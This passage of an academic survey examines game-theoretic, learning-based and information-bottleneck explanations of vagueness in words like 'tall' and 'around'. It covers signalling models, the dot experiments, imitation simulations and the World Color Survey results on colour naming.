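In the example with nine estimates, suppose that the speaker uses an invented signal, A, for exactly three of them, the peaked estimates covering 2 to 6, 1 to 7 and 0 to 8. Using Égré and colleagues' probabilities for these estimates, a listener who knew this rule and heard A would give 4 a probability of 0.29, and 3 and 5 a probability of 0.22 each. A listener who hears "around 4" gives 4 a probability of 0.27 after the rounds of mutual reasoning, and 3 and 5 a probability of 0.22 each. So A, which has an exact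 meaning, conveys almost the same information as "around 4".

A precise report of an estimate can also be short. Scientists write "193 ± 5 cm", and their readers usually take this to describe a bell curve centred on 193. Égré and colleagues note that "around", unlike this notation, specifies neither the curve nor its width. If everyone had a definite estimate in mind and knew the notation, it would be hard to see why anyone would prefer "around 193".

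"Around" may still be easier to learn than an invented signal like A. Its literal meaning gives speaker and listener a starting point, and they can work out a good code from there by reasoning about each other. Someone who understands "around 20" also understands "around 70", whereas each invented signal would need its own convention. But this advantage comes from having a general rule, and the precise phrase "give or take 5" has one too.

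The remaining explanation is that people don't know their own estimates exactly. Égré and Spector raise this possibility at the end of their paper, and Lipman suspects something similar. Égré and Spector's model doesn't represent such people, because its speaker has an exact probability for every number and uses these probabilities to choose the best signal.

### Not knowing the speaker's vocabulary

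Lipman thinks this objection about reporting beliefs doesn't apply to the model in *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2013), in which listeners don't know which words the speaker has available.

The earlier example of guessing heights between 150 and 200 cm shows the effect. Suppose half the speakers know the words "short", "medium" and "tall", the other half know only "short" and "tall", and the listener can't tell which kind is speaking. In the best code, speakers with two words switch from "short" to "tall" at 175 cm. Speakers with three words use "medium" from about 168 to 182 cm and "tall" only above that. A listener who hears "tall" should guess 189 cm, and should consider any height between 175 and 182 cm half as likely as any height above 182 cm.

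| | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Listener knows the speaker's vocabulary | 6.1 cm |
| Listener doesn't know it, speakers use all their words | 6.4 cm |
| Nobody says "medium" | 7.2 cm |

"Tall" would mean the same thing from every speaker only if those who know "medium" stopped using it, and this would increase the error. The best code therefore leaves some uncertainty about what "tall" means. *Language Barriers* shows more generally that optimal signals mix information about the world with information about the speaker's vocabulary.

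An earlier draft by Blume and Board (2009) distinguishes the states a signal indicates from the act it leads to. In the example, "tall" indicates a height above 175 cm from some speakers and above 182 cm from others, but the listener makes the same guess in both cases. The final version adds that communication can suffer badly even if everyone has an adequate vocabulary and everyone knows that everyone does.

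This is a better answer to Lipman than the noisy channels were, because it works under common interest and the speakers gain nothing by becoming more consistent. With many different vocabularies, the listener's two-step uncertainty would approach a smooth curve. But the vagueness still results from an obstacle, and the pair would do better without it. The model also doesn't explain why one person hesitates over whether to call someone who is 178 cm "tall", since each speaker in it has an exact cut-off.

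Lim and Wu, in *Vague language and context dependence*, call language "literally vague" when it is ambiguous because people use words differently in different contexts. In their laboratory experiments, people communicated effectively with such language, even though this required complicated strategic reasoning. They conclude that context dependence is an appealing explanation for vagueness. But context dependence doesn't explain why a word's cut-off isn't sharp within each context.

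### Searching for a tall thief

Van Deemter argues in *Vagueness Facilitates Search* that listeners benefit from understanding words as vague, because this tells them where to look first. In his example, one of an emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and the only witness dies after saying "The thief is tall!" The emperor could take "tall" to mean the tallest 500 and search them in any order. He would then search about 250 people on average if the thief is among them, but about 750 if the witness used the word more loosely and the thief is not. If the witness had said nothing, he would search about 500 on average.

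Now suppose the emperor recognises borderline cases. He considers 100 eunuchs definitely tall, 400 borderline and 500 definitely not tall, and thinks the thief is equally likely to be among the 100 or the 400. If he starts with the 100, he should expect to search about 175 people. Van Deemter proves that adding a borderline group to a two-way division shortens the search whenever the borderline group is no larger than the definitely-not-tall group and is more likely to contain the thief. Searching from the tallest person to the shortest is faster still, if taller people are always more likely to be called tall.

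Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, objects that this search works because "tall" is a matter of degree, not because it is vague. If we defined a word "tall\*" that applied to exactly the tallest 500 eunuchs, the emperor could still line everyone up by height.

Van Deemter anticipates a similar objection, that someone who gave "tall" a sharp cut-off but knew that others drew the line elsewhere would search in the same order. He answers that such a person already understands the word as vague. This seems right, but it means that vagueness results from disagreement between speakers. Van Deemter thinks this disagreement is unavoidable because people's eyes and habits differ.

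The emperor would be better off without the disagreement. Suppose the chance that the witness calls someone tall rises evenly from 0 for the shortest eunuch to 1 for the tallest. The best strategy is then to search from the tallest down, which takes about 333 attempts on average. If the witness and the emperor had agreed that "tall" meant the tallest 500, the search would take about 250 attempts on average.

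The philosopher Rohit Parikh had made a related argument about a woman who asks a friend to find her blue book. Even though the two disagree about which books are blue, the word can shorten the search if they agree about enough of the books. Égré and colleagues note that Parikh compares a vague word with saying nothing, whereas they compare it with precise alternatives.

### Are vague words easier for listeners?

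Lipman's first suggestion was that vague words might take less effort. Green and van Deemter tested this in *Vagueness as Cost Reduction* by asking people to choose between squares containing different numbers of dots. They measured how quickly people responded and how often they chose the wrong square.

In the first experiment, 25 people chose between two squares, each with fewer than ten dots. The instruction was either precise, such as "Choose the square with seven dots", or vague, such as "Choose the square with many dots". There was no overall difference between the two kinds of instruction. When one square had four dots or fewer, which people can recognise without counting, they were faster and more accurate with the precise instruction. When both squares had more than four dots, people were faster with the vague instruction, but only when it referred to the square with more dots.

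The second experiment used larger numbers and 20 new participants. One square always had 25 dots, and the other had between 5 and 45. Participants read the instruction first, and the clock started only when the dots appeared. After a vague instruction, they took 930 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,246 after a precise one, and made half as many errors (4.5 per cent compared with 9.3). The speed advantage shrank as the difference between the squares grew, and disappeared at the largest difference.

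These results are weaker evidence for vagueness than they first appeared, because the vague instructions differed from the precise ones in other ways. They contained no numbers, and with only two squares to choose from, "the square with many dots" had no borderline cases.

The third experiment, with 30 people, used three squares, for example with 16, 25 and 34 dots, and four kinds of instruction:

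| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | the square with 16 dots | a square with about 20 dots |
| Without a number | the square with the fewest dots | a square with few dots |

People took 3,773 milliseconds on average to respond when the instruction contained a number and 1,911 when it didn't. Vagueness had no reliable effect on response time, with or without a number. The vague instructions created borderline cases, since people chose the middle square in 22 per cent of trials with vague instructions, compared with 11 per cent of trials with precise ones, where it was a mistake. Green and van Deemter concluded that their results did more to cast doubt on the idea that vagueness reduces effort than to confirm it.

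Instructions without numbers also make the task easier. People can find the square with the fewest dots by comparing the squares, but to find the one with 16 dots they have to estimate how many each contains. Green and van Deemter, in *The utility of vagueness*, therefore ran a fourth experiment with 38 people, in which every instruction contained a number. In the matching task, people chose a square with "6 dots" or "about 10 dots". In the comparison task, they chose one with "fewer than 20 dots" or "far fewer than 20 dots".

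People were clearly faster at comparison than at matching, by roughly a fifth, and vagueness again had no reliable overall effect. In the comparison task, people responded about 4 per cent faster to vague instructions. Green and van Deemter suspect that this is because, when the squares have 6, 15 and 24 dots, "far fewer than 20" fits only one square, while "fewer than 20" fits two. If so, people responded faster because the instruction was more specific, and the precise "fewer than 10 dots" should work just as well.

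Lanius reports that Green and van Deemter reached a similar conclusion in 2019 after further experiments. People tended to respond faster and more reliably to vague instructions, but other features of the wording could explain this. Lanius draws the same lesson from van Deemter's example of people who forget that an earthquake killed 324,542 people and remember only that it killed "many". "More than 1,000" also leaves out the details, but it isn't vague, because it has a sharp boundary.

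The samples were too small to rule out a slight benefit from vagueness. Green and van Deemter also wrote every instruction knowing exactly how many dots each square contained, so participants had no uncertain estimate to learn about. To test the claim about "around", an experiment would have to give speakers an uncertain estimate and measure how closely their listeners' expectations came to match it.

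## Can imprecise learning and perception blur the boundaries of words?

Noise and imprecise estimates might give vague words a purpose. Several philosophers and linguists have instead looked for what causes vagueness. They keep the similarity game with common interest and accept Lipman's conclusion that a sharp code would do at least as well. But the people in their models forget, make mistakes, generalise from one case to the next, or misjudge what they see. If such people develop a useful code with gradual boundaries, vagueness may be a by-product of how we learn and use words.

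### Remembering only recent conversations

*Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality* (Franke, Jäger and van Rooij, 2011) starts from a standard learning model called fictitious play. Two players play the same game many times. Each records the other's choices, assumes the other will keep choosing with the same frequencies, and picks the best reply. The paper limits this record to the most recent rounds. The sender remembers how the receiver responded to each signal, and the receiver remembers which signal the sender used in each state. A player with no memory of a particular signal or state treats all the possibilities as equally likely.

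If the states are unrelated, forgetting can destroy a good code. Suppose the players have a perfect code for three states and remember only the last five rounds. Once in 81 times, those rounds all had the same state, and the players have forgotten what they do in the other two. The sender then picks one of the two forgotten signals at random, and a new code may replace the old one. In the long run the pair uses every perfect code equally often, so the signals, averaged over the whole history, carry no information about the state.

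Forgetting does less harm when the states lie on a scale, because a player who remembers what worked at 180 cm can infer what will probably work at 181 cm. Franke and colleagues simulated a game with 500 states, three signals and a memory of 200 rounds, and recorded the players' choices between rounds 10,000 and 20,000. The signals divided the scale into three stretches of about equal length, and the boundaries moved back and forth as the players forgot old rounds. Averaged over all the recorded rounds, the boundaries were gradual, and the receiver's guesses for each signal formed a bell-shaped curve around the middle of its stretch.

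At any given moment, however, the sender has an exact boundary. A speaker who remembers that listeners took "short" to mean 161 cm and "tall" to mean 187 cm should switch words at 174 cm. If the remembered guesses later become 164 and 188 cm, the switch moves to 176 cm. This speaker calls someone of 175 cm "tall" in one month and "short" in another, but never hesitates. Members of a community who remember different conversations also have different boundaries, but each member's language is still sharp, which Correia and Franke consider a defect. Any player who picks the best reply to a definite belief will have a sharp boundary, so Franke and colleagues changed how the players choose.

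### Choosing with small errors

People often choose differently on two occasions even though nothing relevant has changed. One explanation is that they judge the value of each option with a small random error and then take whichever looks best. If large errors are rare in a particular way, the probability of choosing option $i$, which has payoff $u_i$, is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

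The number $\lambda$ measures how precisely people choose. At $\lambda=0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they pick the best option more reliably. If both parties choose this way and each has correct beliefs about the other's choice probabilities, economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium.

With two equally likely states, two signals and a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, sender and receiver both follow the code with the same probability $\alpha$, which satisfies

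$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\lambda\alpha}}{e^{\lambda\alpha}+e^{\lambda(1-\alpha)}}.$$

One solution is always $\alpha=\tfrac12$, where the signals mean nothing. Franke and colleagues show that it is the only solution unless $\lambda$ is greater than 2.

We can see why by starting with a receiver who never makes a mistake. At $\lambda=2$, the sender then picks the right signal 88 per cent of the time. But a receiver who knows this gains less from following the signals, and follows them only 82 per cent of the time. The sender now has less reason to choose well and is right 78 per cent of the time. The errors keep feeding on each other until both parties choose at random. Above the threshold, this process stops at a useful code:

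| $\lambda$ | Each party follows the code | They communicate successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 86% | 75% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

Franke and colleagues also simulated a similarity game with 100 states and three signals, where communication starts when $\lambda$ is about 4. At $\lambda=20$, each signal covers about a third of the scale, and its probability falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 across its boundaries. Here the individual speaker is vague and may describe the same person differently on two occasions. This happens mostly near a boundary, where the two words have almost the same payoff and a small error can reverse the choice.

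Franke and Correia, in *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (2018), point out that a speaker who makes this kind of error will, oddly, be almost indifferent between calling a giant "tall" and "short", because both are poor descriptions. Suppose listeners take "short" to mean 165 cm and "tall" to mean 185 cm, and the payoff falls as their interpretation gets further from the true height, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. At $\lambda=10$, the speaker nearly always calls someone of 185 cm "tall", but calls someone of 210 cm "tall" only 61 per cent of the time.

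The oddity comes from the bell-shaped payoff, which treats all very bad guesses as about equally bad. If the loss is squared error instead, the advantage of "tall" keeps growing with height, and speakers always call giants tall.

### Spreading a lesson to similar cases

Animals and people who learn a response to one stimulus tend to respond in the same way to similar ones. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation, and a 1960 review covered 127 studies of it. *The Evolution of Vagueness* (O'Connor, 2013) adds it to a model of reinforcement learning between two individuals.

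In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn. After a round, each adds more balls of the kind just drawn to the same urn, in proportion to the payoff, so successful choices become more likely. Two such learners can come arbitrarily close to a sharp code.

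O'Connor lets the lesson spread. Suppose the state was $s$, the sender used signal $m$, the receiver chose act $a$, and the payoff was $u$. The sender adds balls for signal $m$ to the urn of every state $s'$, and the receiver adds balls for every act $a'$ to the urn of signal $m$, in the amounts

$$u\,e^{-2(s'-s)^2/r^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u\,e^{-2(a'-a)^2/r^2}.$$

The width $r$ sets how far learning spreads, and as $r$ shrinks to zero we recover the ordinary rule. The payoff falls off in the same way with the distance between state and act.

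In O'Connor's example there are ten states and two signals. The state is 5, the sender uses signal 1, and the receiver chooses act 6, which is one step off and earns 4.61 out of a possible 5. With $r=2$, the sender adds 4.61 balls for signal 1 in state 5, 2.79 in states 4 and 6, and 0.62 in states 3 and 7. The probability that the sender will use signal 1 is then:

| State | Ordinary learning | With generalisation |
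|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A sender who generalises learns about several states from one success. But when sender and receiver succeed near the boundary between two signals, the sender also becomes more likely to use the same signal just across the boundary, where the other signal works better. The boundary therefore stays blurred however long they play. Each speaker is individually vague, because the speaker's own urns for states near the boundary contain a mixture of both signals. In O'Connor's simulations, wider generalisation led to vaguer codes.

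The advantage is faster learning. O'Connor measures success as the pair's expected payoff divided by the best code's expected payoff. After a million rounds with 1,000 states and four signals, learners with $r=20$ reached 0.89, while ordinary learners reached only 0.41. The ordinary receiver has to try 1,000 acts for each of the four signals, and can't use what it learns about one act to judge the next.

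Narrower generalisation does better if the learners have enough time. With 200 states and 40 signals, the widest generalisation O'Connor tried was best after 100,000 rounds, a medium width after a million, and a narrower one after ten million. With 50 states and 10 signals, narrow generalisation was already better in much shorter runs. In the 200-state game with a million rounds, the widest generalisation did worse than the narrower ones with 40 signals but better with 10, because fewer signals have fewer boundaries to blur. Words like "tall" fit the conditions that favour wide generalisation well, since a few of them cover many heights.

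The result may seem to be built into the learning rule. O'Connor replies that every model's results are built in to some degree, that this is a fault only if the modeller added unnatural features to get them, and that generalisation is one of the best-documented facts about learning. This is a fair defence of assuming generalisation, but it doesn't settle how wide the generalisation should be, and the amount of vagueness depends on that width.

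### Imitating people who see things differently

Franke and Correia get a similar result without assuming that anyone generalises. In their model, people copy the words of successful speakers but sometimes mistake one state for a similar one. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, in which two people had to identify 16 semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line. Over more than 9,000 trials, one was right about 44 per cent of the time and the other about 35 per cent.

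Suppose heights come in steps of 5 cm. People judge a height correctly 80 per cent of the time, one step too high 10 per cent of the time, and one step too low 10 per cent of the time. At first, everyone says "tall" for anyone who looks 175 cm or more. A learner sees a person who looks 175 cm tall and hears what another speaker calls that person. The other speaker may judge the height differently, and says "short" 17 per cent of the time. For a person who looks 170 cm tall to the learner, the other speaker says "tall" equally often. A learner who copies this usage will have a blurred boundary between the words, although everyone began with the same sharp rule.

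Success pulls the other way, because learners are more likely to adopt a word that works. Suppose listeners guess 160 cm for "short" and 185 cm for "tall", and a guess that is $d$ cm off earns $e^{-d^2/400}$. At 180 cm, "tall" earns about two and a half times as much as "short", so few learners adopt the wrong word. At 175 cm it earns only 37 per cent more, and the blurring is harder to undo. If we repeat both steps many times and keep the listeners' guesses fixed, the share of speakers who say "tall" settles at these values:

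| How tall the person looks | Speakers who say "tall" |
|---|---|
| 165 cm | 2% |
| 170 cm | 23% |
| 175 cm | 77% |
| 180 cm | 98% |

In general, let $\sigma(m\mid t)$ be the share of senders who use signal $m$ when they perceive state $t$. Its value after one round of imitation is

$$\sigma'(m\mid t)\;\propto\;P_o(m\mid t)\;EU(m,t),$$

where $P_o(m\mid t)$ is the probability that someone who perceives $t$ observes another sender using $m$, and $EU(m,t)$ is the expected payoff of using $m$. Both allow for misperception. A matching equation describes the receivers, who may also aim at one interpretation and end up with a similar one. If nobody ever confuses two states, $P_o(m\mid t)$ is just $\sigma(m\mid t)$, and the equation becomes the replicator dynamics, applied to each state separately. People in this model copy the use of a single word and not a whole code.

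The model has three parameters, $n$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The states are $n$ points spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance of confusing two states at distance $d$ is proportional to $e^{-d^2/\alpha^2}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means poorer perception. The payoff for a guess at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/\beta^2}$, so a larger $\beta$ means the parties tolerate rougher guesses. On a scale from 150 to 200 cm, $\alpha=0.05$ means that people mistake a height for one 2.5 cm away 37 per cent as often as they judge it correctly.

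Franke and Correia ran 50 simulations for each of 80 combinations of these parameters, with two signals and random starting strategies. Each run lasted up to 200 rounds. In one run with 90 states and perfect perception, the senders had not settled after 200 rounds, and one signal covered separate stretches of the scale. An otherwise identical run with $\alpha=0.05$ settled after 99 rounds, and each signal covered one stretch, with a gradual boundary between them. Across the simulations, every run with enough imprecision settled, and every signal covered a single stretch.

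Under perfect perception, people learn the word for each height separately, so neighbouring heights can end up with different words. When people confuse neighbouring heights, what they learn for one also affects the other. Franke and Correia call this generalisation without generalisers.

Codes from separate runs also became more alike as imprecision ($\alpha$) rose, except in which signal stood for which half of the scale. With six states and perfect perception, two runs with identical settings settled on codes that earned 99 and 89 per cent of the highest possible payoff. A sender from one run did better with a receiver from another when imprecision was moderate than when perception was perfect.

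The tidy, vague codes usually earned slightly less within each population. In the 90-state example, the tidy vague code earned 95 per cent of the highest possible payoff, while the untidy sharp one earned 99 per cent. Tidiness therefore didn't help people who already shared a code, though it would help strangers from two different communities. Imel and colleagues, who reuse this dynamic, also find that noisy imitation limits how accurate a vocabulary can become.

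Franke and Correia derive the equation by assuming that each person always uses the same word for the same perceived height, so strictly speaking only the population's use of words is vague. But they say they assume this for convenience. A single speaker who misjudges heights, like the friend in the airport game, may use different words for the same person on two occasions.

### Do vaguer learners win?

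Vagueness could have an indirect benefit through faster learning. If people who generalise, or who see imprecisely, get a working code sooner, they might displace more precise learners before those learners catch up.

*Evolving to Generalize* (O'Connor 2015) tests imprecise learning in a game without signals, where a single learner observes a state and must choose a suitable act. In the long run, a learner who carries over lessons from one state to another always does worse than one who doesn't. In an example with two states, where a good act has a payoff of 2 and a poor one 1, a learner who carries over a tenth of each lesson to the other state chooses the better act only about five times in six, however long it practises.

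Generalisation can still evolve if the environment keeps changing. When O'Connor gave learners a new game with 100 states every 1,000 rounds, a population of ordinary learners and four kinds of generalisers evolved to use a medium width of generalisation. O'Connor adds that many tasks have far more states than acts. A bird learning which blackberries to eat meets hundreds of slightly different berries, but can only eat or leave each one. Generalisation then causes mistakes only at the border between edible and inedible berries.

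O'Connor concedes in a footnote that a learner who generalised at first and became more precise later could do better than either kind. Animals do learn to make finer distinctions when the distinctions affect their rewards. A learner who did this would learn quickly at first and still end up with a fairly sharp boundary, so the argument from speed explains why people start out vague better than it explains why they stay vague.

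In a harder test of the idea, Correia and Franke let populations with different degrees of imprecision compete in the signalling game. People inherit how precisely they perceive and imitate, but learn their words. After each round of imitation, each population's share grows in proportion to the payoff its members earn from playing with members of all the populations. Newcomers with random strategies then replace 5 per cent of each population. The game has 30 states and two signals, and Correia and Franke ran each version 25 times for 200 rounds.

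In one version, people learn from anyone they meet. The precise population gained ground in every run, whether it faced one imprecise population ($\alpha=0.05$) or two ($\alpha=0.05$ and $0.1$). The imprecise populations lost their head start because the precise learners copied them, and so reached an orderly code sooner than they would have alone. Copying also made the precise learners vaguer. The change was slow, and no population had reached much more than 70 per cent by the end.

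In the other version, people still talk to everyone but learn only from their own population. With two populations, the imprecise one eliminated the precise one in 8 of the 25 runs. With three, the precise population died out in 4 of the 25 runs, and the moderately imprecise population, not the least precise one, won those runs.

These victories depend a good deal on which convention each population adopts. The game has two equally good codes that use the signals in opposite ways, and people with opposite codes misunderstand each other as badly as the game allows. In six of the eight runs that the imprecise population won against a single rival, the two had settled near opposite codes. Once one population is larger, its members mostly meet people who understand them, so its lead grows even if its code is less precise.

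But settling early didn't decide the outcome on its own. In several runs the imprecise population reached an orderly code much sooner and still lost, and in a few it won even though the precise population had also settled early. Correia and Franke conclude that several factors together determine which population wins, including an early payoff advantage.

People don't usually learn words only from those who see equally well, so the version in which everyone learns from everyone seems closer to ordinary life. The model also doesn't let a type of imitator return once it has died out. If a few precise imitators could reappear and learn the established code from their neighbours, the first version suggests that they would become more common again. The simulations show that vague speakers can replace precise ones, but only under conditions that real languages probably don't often meet.

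### Are the speakers barred from a sharp code?

In all four models a sharp code would still earn more, and the agents miss it because the modeller has given them a short memory, unsteady judgement or poor eyesight. Correia and Franke themselves object that the ideal strategy is "seemingly barred from the agents in an artificial manner", and ask whether more rational agents, such as human beings, couldn't find it.

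Part of their reply is that the limits are real. People have to learn a language quickly from few examples, and no two people hear the same ones. A learner who waited for someone to confirm each new use of a word would hardly be able to speak. The comparison with an ideal code also leaves out the years in which the ideal learner communicates badly.

Imprecise learning and perception explain why people don't start with sharp boundaries. They are less convincing against Lipman's point that adults could agree on a height and use a tape measure. But the choice of word matters least near the boundary, as the airport game showed, so even a weak tendency to generalise or misperceive can keep the boundary blurred.

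Correia and Franke also argue that we should judge a way of learning or choosing by how well it does across many different games, since people play many at once and rarely know exactly which one they are in. A habit that loses a little in each game may be the best one overall. They add that a rational person's beliefs about how others use a word should match how others actually use it. If 60 per cent of speakers call a 178 cm man tall, a rational person should believe that 60 per cent do.

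Franke has since argued that vagueness in a population is natural, because speakers differ in how they learned their words and in what they perceive. Franke also argues that, given those differences, having a vague meaning in mind helps each speaker and may even be essential, because it lets speakers adapt to one another.

Suppose heights are spread evenly between 150 and 200 cm, and speakers have exact cut-offs for "tall" anywhere from 170 to 180 cm. A listener who knows this should guess about 187 cm on hearing "tall". If the listener then hears one speaker apply the word to someone who is plainly 172 cm, that speaker's cut-off must be between 170 and 172 cm, and the best guess for the speaker's next "tall" falls to 185.5 cm. A listener who was certain that everyone's cut-off was 175 cm would have to dismiss the remark as a mistake and keep guessing 187.5 cm. The adjustment removes only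 about 5 per cent of the remaining squared error, but listeners could make similar adjustments for every speaker they know and for many words.

The argument gives speakers a reason to keep an open mind about where "tall" begins, even when both sides want the same thing. But the benefit depends on speakers disagreeing, as in the search for the tall thief. The listener in the example could also still use a sharp cut-off when speaking, so we need errors of judgement, generalisation or imprecise perception to explain why a single person hesitates.

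## How close do real vocabularies come to the best compromise between simplicity and accuracy?

In the models of imprecise learning, a sharp code would always do better. Some researchers instead lower a code's score as its words carry more information, and under this scoring the best boundary between two words can be gradual.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues proposed this account in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) to explain why languages differ in their colour words and why those differences are limited. They used the information bottleneck, a rule for compressing data while keeping as much as possible of the information that matters for a particular purpose. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published it in 1999.

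### Complexity and accuracy

Suppose a speaker sees a person or a colour and forms a belief about its true state $U$. This belief, called the speaker's meaning $M$, assigns probabilities to the possible states because nobody sees perfectly. The speaker chooses a word $W$, and a listener who knows how the speaker uses words averages the beliefs that could have led to that word.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, on average and in bits. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Between the meaning and the word, it is

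$$I(M;W)=\sum_{m,w}p(m)\,q(w\mid m)\log_2\frac{q(w\mid m)}{q(w)},$$

where $p(m)$ is how often the speaker needs to express meaning $m$, $q(w\mid m)$ is the probability of using word $w$ for it, and $q(w)$ is how often the speaker uses $w$ overall. Zaslavsky and colleagues call this the complexity of the vocabulary. It is zero if one word covers everything and highest if every meaning has its own word. Accuracy is $I(W;U)$, the information that the word gives about the true state. The best vocabulary minimises

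$$I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;U),$$

so $\beta$ is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth. A word can't give more information about the true state than about the speaker's belief, so a vocabulary is only worth having if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

Suppose three heights, 170, 175 and 180 cm, are equally common. A speaker who sees someone 170 or 180 cm tall gives the correct height a probability of 80 per cent and 175 cm a probability of 20 per cent. If the person is 175 cm tall, the speaker gives 60 per cent to 175 cm and 20 per cent to each of the other heights.

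Until $\beta$ passes about 1.56, the best speaker chooses words without regard to height, because the gain in accuracy doesn't justify the added complexity. At $\beta=1.7$ the best speaker uses "tall" 16 per cent of the time at 170 cm, 50 per cent at 175 cm and 84 per cent at 180 cm. This code has a complexity of 0.24 bits and an accuracy of 0.15 bits. At $\beta=2$ the three percentages are 5, 50 and 95, complexity is 0.46 bits and accuracy is 0.27 bits. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best code gives each height its own word. Complexity is then 1.58 bits and accuracy is 0.65 bits, which is all the information the speaker has about the height.

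### Why a gradual boundary can win

At $\beta=2$ the gradual code beats every alternative, even if the speaker has more than two words available:

| Code | Complexity | Accuracy | Complexity − 2 × accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen without regard to height | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Short" for 170 cm, "tall" for 175 and 180 | 0.918 | 0.437 | 0.044 |
| The same, but with a coin toss at 175 cm | 0.667 | 0.354 | −0.041 |
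| "Tall" 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time | 0.465 | 0.272 | −0.079 |
| A separate word for each height | 1.585 | 0.647 | 0.292 |

A speaker who tosses a coin at 175 cm follows one sharp code half the time and its mirror image the other half. Each sharp code scores 0.044, but the mixture scores higher. Complexity involves the logarithms of the probabilities of use, so the complexity of a mixture is usually lower than the average complexity of its parts. Mixing also lowers accuracy, from 0.437 to 0.354, but at $\beta=2$ the fall in complexity outweighs this loss. Lipman's proof does not apply here because it depends on the payoff of a mixture being the average of the payoffs of its parts.

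Gradual boundaries also depend on the speaker's uncertainty. If the speaker always knew the exact height, complexity and accuracy would be equal for every code, and whenever $\beta$ was above 1 the best speaker would distinguish as many heights as the words allowed, with sharp boundaries. Gradual boundaries help only if complexity is penalised and neighbouring states are hard to tell apart.

### Is information a burden on speakers?

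Information theorists interpret $I(M;W)$ as the smallest average number of bits needed to encode the speaker's meanings. Reaching that minimum generally requires encoding many meanings together, but people name one thing at a time. The speaker who tosses a coin at 175 cm saves a quarter of a bit by this measure, but still has to know two words and say one of them.

The measure has other properties that make it hard to equate with effort. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* reports a 2025 finding by Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen that complexity often stays the same when a language gains synonyms. If English speakers replaced "tall" with "lofty" at random half the time, learners would have an extra word to memorise, but $I(M;W)$ wouldn't change. When each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word. "Short" and "tall",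 divided at the median height, have a complexity of one bit. So do "middling" and "extreme", if speakers use them equally often, even though "extreme" would cover both very short and very tall people.

Other measures of simplicity favour sharp boundaries. Zaslavsky and colleagues compare their account with an earlier one by Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay, in which efficient vocabularies have sharp boundaries. Studies of other parts of the vocabulary often measure complexity by the length of the shortest rule that defines a word, and a rule with a fixed cut-off is at least as short as one with a sliding scale of probabilities.

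Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, study a measure of complexity that is easier to connect with mental work. It is the mutual information between the earlier and later parts of a stream of speech, which a person processing the speech in order has to carry forward. Human languages score lower on this measure than artificial baselines in their sounds, grammar and word meanings. This helps to explain why we break messages into words and phrases, but it doesn't show that people find "tall" harder to use with a sharp boundary than with a vague one.

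The bottleneck account shows that vagueness can be optimal if each bit takes speakers effort. The evidence that it does is indirect and comes mainly from how closely existing vocabularies match the account's predictions.

### Colour words

The best data come from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages of nonindustrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English. They represented each chip as a narrow probability distribution in a colour space where distance roughly matches perceived difference. They calculated the curve of best possible accuracy at each level of complexity, and looked for the value of $\beta$ at which each language came closest to its optimum.

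The languages lie close to the curve, and the best-fitting $\beta$ averages 1.03. People distinguish colours much more finely than the speaker in the example distinguishes heights, so words start to improve the tradeoff when $\beta$ is barely above 1. The languages are on the steepest part of the curve, where extra complexity adds most to accuracy.

The earlier account by Regier and colleagues makes a useful comparison, and Zaslavsky and colleagues tested both on languages they had left out when estimating how often people need each colour:

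| | Bottleneck account | Earlier account |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall from the optimum | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Mismatch with the full pattern of naming | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Mismatch with the most common name for each chip | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the two accounts predict the most common name for each colour equally well. The bottleneck account better predicts how much people agree on that name, which is where gradual boundaries matter. Agarabi and Dyimini, for example, both have six main colour categories, but speakers agree on blue much more in Dyimini. The bottleneck account places the two languages at nearby values of $\beta$, just after blue emerges as a category, and predicts weak agreement about blue at values between about 1.026 and 1.033.

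However, each language's naming pattern is an average over its speakers. The colour data therefore support the account as a description of how communities use words, but they don't show whether individual speakers are vague.

One clear failure of the account concerns yellow. The simplest vocabularies should have a prominent yellow category first, followed by black, white and red, but those in the survey have black, white and red and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient but not optimal.

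The results also depend on the estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred this from the naming data and assumed it was the same for every language. If people need all colours equally often, the average shortfall rises only to 0.24, but the mismatch with the full pattern of naming more than doubles, to 0.39. Coming close to the curve is therefore a weaker result than matching the actual colour categories.

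### Change over time and other vocabularies

In 2022, Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether a vocabulary stays efficient as it changes, using records made 40 years apart of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Nafaanra gained more and finer colour terms but stayed close to the optimum. This is better evidence than another one-time survey would be, because the vocabulary could have moved away from the optimum as it changed. However, the study covers only one language at two points in time.

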